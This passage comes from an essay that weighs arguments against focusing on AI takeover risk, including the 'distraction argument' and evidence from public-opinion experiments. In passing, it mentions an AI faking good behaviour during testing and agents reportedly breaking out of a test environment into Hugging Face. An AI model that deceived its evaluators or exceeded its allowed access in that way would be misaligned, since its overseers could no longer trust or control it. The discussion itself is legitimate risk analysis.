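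Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't follow. To know which human errors would matter most, someone has to study how an AI takeover might happen. A general campaign against carelessness wouldn't reveal that an AI might fake good behaviour during testing. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may get only one chance to deal with a superintelligent AI, whereas people usually learn to use a technology safely after a few accidents.

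The argument is right that many serious risks from AI have familiar human causes and familiar remedies. If LeCun is correct about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a better-engineered test environment would have stopped them. But classifying a danger as human doesn't make it smaller, because moving a percentage point from *a* to *h′* leaves the total risk almost unchanged.

### The distraction argument

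Cerf and Waytz think alarm about AI draws attention away from dangerous people. A more common complaint is that it draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, false news and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this complaint as the distraction argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they press for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms.

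The evidence for the first premise is weak. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Executives in other industries have long had great influence over policy, and tobacco and energy companies usually used that influence to play down risks. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from AI while signing several about current problems such as deepfakes. A year later, the state passed a law on the most advanced models, so it eventually legislated on both kinds of problem.

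The second premise assumes that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more than catastrophes did.

People can worry about several AI risks at once, but they have limited money and time to work on them. A researcher who spends the year on AI takeover can't spend it on biased hiring software, and a parliament has time for only so many bills. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs like this. For example, removing bigoted text from training data could make a model fairer without making a takeover any less likely. There is a good case for starting with work that would help with both problems,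 such as independent testing before release.

None of this affects how much risk is acceptable. A town council might spend too many meetings on the chlorine tank and too few on the schools, but changing the agenda wouldn't make the tank safer.
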